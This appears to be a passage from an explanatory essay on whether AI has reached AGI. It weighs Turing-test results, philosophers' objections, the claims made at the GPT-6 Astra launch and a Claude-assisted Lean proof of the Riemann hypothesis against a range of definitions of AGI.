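| System | How often judges took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing the character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, playing the character | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no character | 36% |
| ELIZA, a program from the 1960s | 23% |
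| GPT-4o, no character | 21% |

If judges couldn't tell GPT-4.5 from real people, they would have picked it as the human about 50% of the time. The 73% result means that they did detect some difference, and mostly drew the wrong conclusion from it. Even without the character, GPT-4.5 did well enough by Turing's own figure, since judges then identified the person correctly 64% of the time.

The character, which the experimenters wrote, made a large difference. Benjamin Bergen, one of the two experimenters, told PsyPost that models seem able to appear human but less able to work out how to do so. This is a limitation, but a fairly specialized one, since few people have ever had to work out how to seem human.

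Jones and Bergen regard the test as a measure of how humanlike a system is, and only indirectly of how intelligent it is. A machine that instantly multiplied two ten-digit numbers, for example, would reveal that it wasn't human. The ELIZA result also shows that a five-minute test can be lenient. ELIZA mostly turns the user's remarks into questions, yet judges picked it over a real person as the human almost a quarter of the time. The experiment is good evidence that AI can hold an ordinary short conversation. For anything more demanding, Chen and colleagues have to rely on their second level of evidence.

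### Whether it matters how a system was made

Tim Maudlin, in his comment on Daily Nous, accepts that we infer other people's intelligence from what they do, but thinks a good inference uses all the available information. We know that other people have brains like ours, grew up and went to school, and that a large team of engineers built the language model. Maudlin compares this to judging whether a piece of fruit is real. A quick look is enough in a grocery store, but not if you know that many people have been making imitation fruit and that you might be holding some.

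Suppose a theater's prop room contains 100 apples, 90 of them wax, and half of the wax ones look real at a glance. Then 55 apples look real but only 10 are, so an apple that looks real has an 18% chance of being real. In a grocery store where one apple in 10,000 is wax, an apple that looks real at a glance almost certainly is.

Maudlin is therefore right that a machine's origin is relevant, and we can't simply dismiss it as bias in step 3. But an apple's origin only determines how much testing it needs. If only one wax apple in 1,000 would pass a bite test, you can be 99% sure that an apple that passes is real, even in the prop room.

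Another commenter asks him whether any performance would persuade him that a system very unlike us was intelligent. He answers that performance alone never could, because a lookup table could perform just as well without being intelligent. But language models are far too small to work that way in a long conversation. There is more reason to be suspicious of performances that imitation can produce. Developers trained these models on human writing, so it isn't very surprising that they sound human. There is less reason to be suspicious of a correct solution to a problem that nobody had solved, because the model had no existing solution to copy.

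Vannacci (2026) makes a stronger claim in *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*. He says Chen and colleagues compare the outputs of people and language models as if both were black boxes, when only the human mind is one. In his view, we built the models and know that they work by statistically optimizing token prediction, which is enough to explain their behavior without appealing to intelligence. To establish AGI, he argues, we would need evidence that a system's behavior can't be fully explained by the mechanism that generates it.

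This standard seems impossible for any program to meet, because everything a computer does follows from its mechanism. Yet Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle. The standard would also exclude people if neuroscientists ever fully explained the brain. A surgeon would still be skilled even if a complete account of her neurons explained every movement of her hands.

He also overstates how much token prediction explains. It describes what training rewarded, as natural selection describes what evolution rewarded, but neither explains how a particular mind gets from a question to an answer. Leon Bergen, who wrote the *Nature* commentary with three others, told Johnson that we lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Predicting text well may also take intelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues in Musser's article that predicting the next word takes considerable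 knowledge of the world as well as grammar. To continue a detective story correctly, for instance, you may need to work out who did it.

Other readers question step 2, the claim that models do as much as people. In the Daily Nous discussion, Elisa Freschi objects that models make kinds of mistakes that people don't. A commenter called nikolasdi adds that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly where her knowledge runs out, and that most of her errors will probably be there, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. This is a good objection because experiments could settle it. So far the evidence is mixed. GPT-5 got no points for avoiding fabrication in the 2025 assessment by Hendrycks and colleagues, but the best bots now do about as well as professionals at forecasting, which depends on knowing how unsure to be.

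### A definition that changes partway through

Daniel Story, another of the philosophers commenting on Daily Nous, argues that Chen and colleagues' definition of AGI is anthropocentric, an objection that doesn't depend on any evidence about machines. They take their list of tasks from what humans can do, but when critics say that some human cognitive tasks involve moving a body, they reply that requiring this of AGI reflects an "anthropocentric bias". Story concludes that an alien who communicated only by radio might well be intelligent but still wouldn't have AGI as they define it.

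They could reply that moving a body isn't a cognitive task. They mention Stephen Hawking, whose paralysis didn't reduce his intelligence, and most definitions of AGI leave out physical tasks for much the same reason. That would be consistent, but it has nothing to do with bias, and it requires deciding which tasks count as cognitive. Threading a needle probably doesn't count, but parking a truck in a narrow yard takes a lot of spatial reasoning, and someone could reasonably classify it either way.

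Story's objection also applies to the rest of the argument. We consider an individual person generally intelligent even though she can't do most of the things people can do. By that standard, models may easily qualify. But evidence that a model is as generally intelligent as an individual person doesn't establish that it can do almost all the cognitive tasks people can do. *Turing cycles*, a blog post about the commentary, criticizes a similar slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that makes people think of superintelligence or a robot from *Star Wars*. It describes human-level intelligence as many intertwined abilities, so the answer to the commentary's title question may be yes in one sense and no in another.

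Will Conner, who finds it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals, suspects a related confusion about bodies. He says the serious reason for requiring a body is that general intelligence may depend on getting feedback from one's surroundings and adapting to it. On this view, an alien that communicates by radio or a brain in a vat might be intelligent in some sense without being *generally* intelligent. This is a fair objection to the commentary, which answers critics who want a body for its own sake. It is less of a problem for the AI systems of late 2026, because a model that plays an unfamiliar game or runs experiments gets feedback after every move and changes what it does next.

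Story and Conner mainly dispute what the words mean, Freschi disputes how well the models perform, and Vannacci disputes what we can infer from performance. Maudlin disputes both the definition and the inference. Better results would help address Freschi's objection, and part of Maudlin's if imitation were his only worry, but no improvement in results would address Story's.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

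The next big dispute began when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Fried (2026) writes in *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra was AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he was vaguer about the date, saying that AI would cross "most people's AGI threshold" with the previous model, Astra or the next one.

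A few days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors and that 400,000 more were on the way. Huang may be right, but he has a commercial interest in praising OpenAI because it is an Nvidia customer.

Neither man named a test. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) quotes Brockman calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, now that no contract depends on it, a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that the term has become marketing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently said much the same, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

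In the same article, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but "essentially all tasks" leaves room for a few such failures. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said that, on the public evidence, she doesn't believe Astra has achieved AGI, because there is no definition stable enough to judge it by. That is a good reason to reject the claim as Brockman and Huang made it, but we can still choose a particular definition and check whether Astra meets it.

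AGI Society, an organization of researchers in the field, tried something like this a week after the launch. It noted that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted, and compared the evidence on Astra with tests proposed over the years. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a robot to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Computer scientist Nils Nilsson's employment test is whether machines can do the jobs that people do for pay. The Lovelace test requires a system to create something that its designers can't explain from its design. Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks, and said that succeeding at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

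Nobody had tested Astra on several of these. The society could cite only earlier GPT models' results on the Turing and Lovelace tests. It also warned against crediting one system with what another has done. Within days of the launch, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra only translated it into a form that a computer could check, but people took it as further evidence about Astra.

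The scores that did exist for Astra were very uneven.

| Test | What it involves | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complex professional tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work in a text-only command window | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert-level questions | 57.2% |
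| AutomationBench | Processes like those in an ordinary office | 41.4% |

People call this a jagged profile. Hardly anyone could solve most of the FrontierMath problems, while many people carry out office processes for a living. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because each test's designers choose how hard to make it, and these figures come without human scores. On AutomationBench, 41.4% would be better than human if experienced office workers got 35% under the same conditions, but it would show a serious gap if they got 95%. That gap would matter more for most definitions of AGI than anything in the top row.

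Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, though it does them faster. That may fall short of superintelligence, but AGI only has to match people. To show that Astra isn't AGI, Goertzel would need examples of things he can do that it can't. He offers one, a creative spark, which is hard to test.

### The Riemann hypothesis

A better example of what AI can do with a new problem came two and a half months later. The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their subject. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. According to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous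 problem*, the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several checkers on the proof the next day and confirmed that it is correct.

*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses a proof that the model could not have copied, because its training data contained none. The title refers to critics who had often called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they only recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail at anything truly new. That prediction was wrong, whether or not the models understand what they produce. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists other results from the same ten days, including proofs that separate important classes of algebraic problems, and conjectures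 that a 16-year-old solved with AI software running from her laptop.

In February, Chen and colleagues reserved their highest level of evidence for revolutionary discoveries. By November, it was reasonable to say that AI had reached that level in mathematics, at least when working with people.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it shows AGI has arrived. One of his reasons is that AGI would not have needed a mathematician to guide the work for months. That is not enough to rule out AGI, because human mathematicians also rely on one another, and a system could match nearly everyone at nearly everything and still need an exceptional collaborator to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The guidance does matter to the narrower question of whether AI can choose a promising approach. Alpöge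 did a good deal of the choosing, and models trailed experienced researchers at this kind of judgment in the TASTE experiment. The proof is therefore stronger evidence of what AI can do once it has a direction than of whether it can choose one.

Marcus's other argument, that the result may not extend to other fields, is more convincing. Lean can check whether each step of a proof is valid, and Claude could draw on more than two million lines of mathematics that people had already translated into Lean. Medicine and business have no equivalent. A surgeon, for example, can't run a program to check whether her decision to operate is correct. Marcus compares the result to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which was impressive but didn't carry over to much else.

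Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same feature. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his view that the methods should generalize to making AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He adds that, a week before the proof, forecasters didn't expect one until 2035. The comparison with Deep Blue seems too dismissive, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and answers medical questions. But Marcus and Yudkowsky largely agree that progress will be fastest wherever a computer can check the answer. Judgment is mostly needed for questions whose answers a computer can't check.

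De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, challenge the word "proof" instead. They think a real proof has to be something people can share and follow, and has to give them insight, which 17 million lines of code don't. Like Story's objection, this one would stand however many checkers confirmed the result. It also means that a list of what mathematicians do should include two separate tasks, establishing that the hypothesis is true and explaining to mathematicians why it is true.

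### The verdict under each definition

"Does AI already meet the definition?" has different answers for different definitions. The table starts with the most lenient.

| Standard | Does AI meet it in December 2026? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Passing for human in five minutes of typed conversation | Yes, since 2025 | Judges preferred GPT-4.5 to real people |
| Generality at any level of skill | Yes, since about 2023 | Language models can attempt almost any task in words |
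| General intelligence by the standard we apply to an individual person | Yes, if behavior is good enough evidence | Expert-level work in many fields |
| Competent AGI, at or above the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | Untested, but plausible for short tasks | Nobody has agreed on a list of tasks |
| Above the median adult in all ten of Google DeepMind's faculties | Untested | No results yet |
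| Learning any skill a human can, as efficiently | Untested as a whole | Yes for small video games, unknown for most skills |
| A full score on the ten abilities of a well-educated adult | Very probably not | GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100, and later models have no official score |
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Almost certainly not | Much paid work is physical, and results on office work are middling |
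| Matching people at essentially all cognitive tasks | Probably not | Long assignments that depend on experience |
| Matching people at essentially all tasks, including physical ones | No | Cooking, nursing, plumbing |

Most definitions of intelligence, unlike definitions of AGI, don't set a threshold. Under the three-part definition, current AI is intelligent to a high degree, because it processes and stores information in pursuit of a very wide range of objectives. Legg and Hutter's formula would also give current AI a score, but nobody can compute that score.

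In Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argue that AI is already generally intelligent. They compare the language models of 2023 with ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognized as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and often broke down, but it was general in a way that earlier calculating machines weren't. The comparison is apt, and it explains why their verdict satisfies so few people. A system that attempts everything and does much of it badly doesn't match a person, just as ENIAC didn't match a modern computer.

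OpenAI's charter contains the standard about economically valuable work, but Brockman didn't apply it when he welcomed reporters to the AGI era, and doing so would have been difficult. Nobody has compared AI with people across most of the economy, but a system that can't do physical tasks such as lifting a patient or rewiring a kitchen can't do a large share of paid work. The charter also requires systems to be "highly autonomous", which makes a 41.4% success rate on office processes a bigger problem, because somebody has to find and fix the failures.

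The second-to-last row is closest to what most people mean by AGI, and it is the hardest to decide. On tasks that take an afternoon or less and come with clear instructions, AI now matches or beats typical adults so often that exceptions are hard to find. It is more likely to fall short on tasks that last for months, because people improve with experience, while a model with fixed weights can only refer to its notes. Reliability also matters more as tasks get longer. If each of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time and nobody catches the errors, the whole job succeeds only about 36% of the time.

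The evidence for this gap is thin. An AI-run shop lost money, but there was no human-run shop to compare it with, and hardly anyone has tested people and AI systems on the same months-long assignment. Such a test could change the answer from "probably not" to "yes" without any new invention if the AI system did well, or to a firm "no" if it did badly. The answer may also depend on the harness.

### Arriving somewhere with no border

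Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares reaching AGI to arriving in a region that has no sharp border. People driving from Paris to the Alps, for example, will all agree that they haven't arrived while they are still in the suburbs, even if one thinks the Alps begin at the first foothills and another at the snow line. They may not know that they disagree, and they will start to argue only when the road begins to climb.

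In 2015 the answer in every row of the table was no, so people could use "AGI" for years without noticing that they meant different things by it. Now the answer is yes in some rows, no in others, and pending a test in the rest, so each new model can increase the disagreement even when everyone accepts the same facts about what it can do. Brockman was looking at a system that operates a computer and learns new games, while Walsh was thinking of things an eight-year-old can do that the system can't.

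Chen and colleagues are right that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but some answers are still better than others, because a definition with a vague border can still have clear cases on either side. If AI also came to match skilled people at long assignments and physical work, the choice of definition would matter much less, because AI would then be a clear case.
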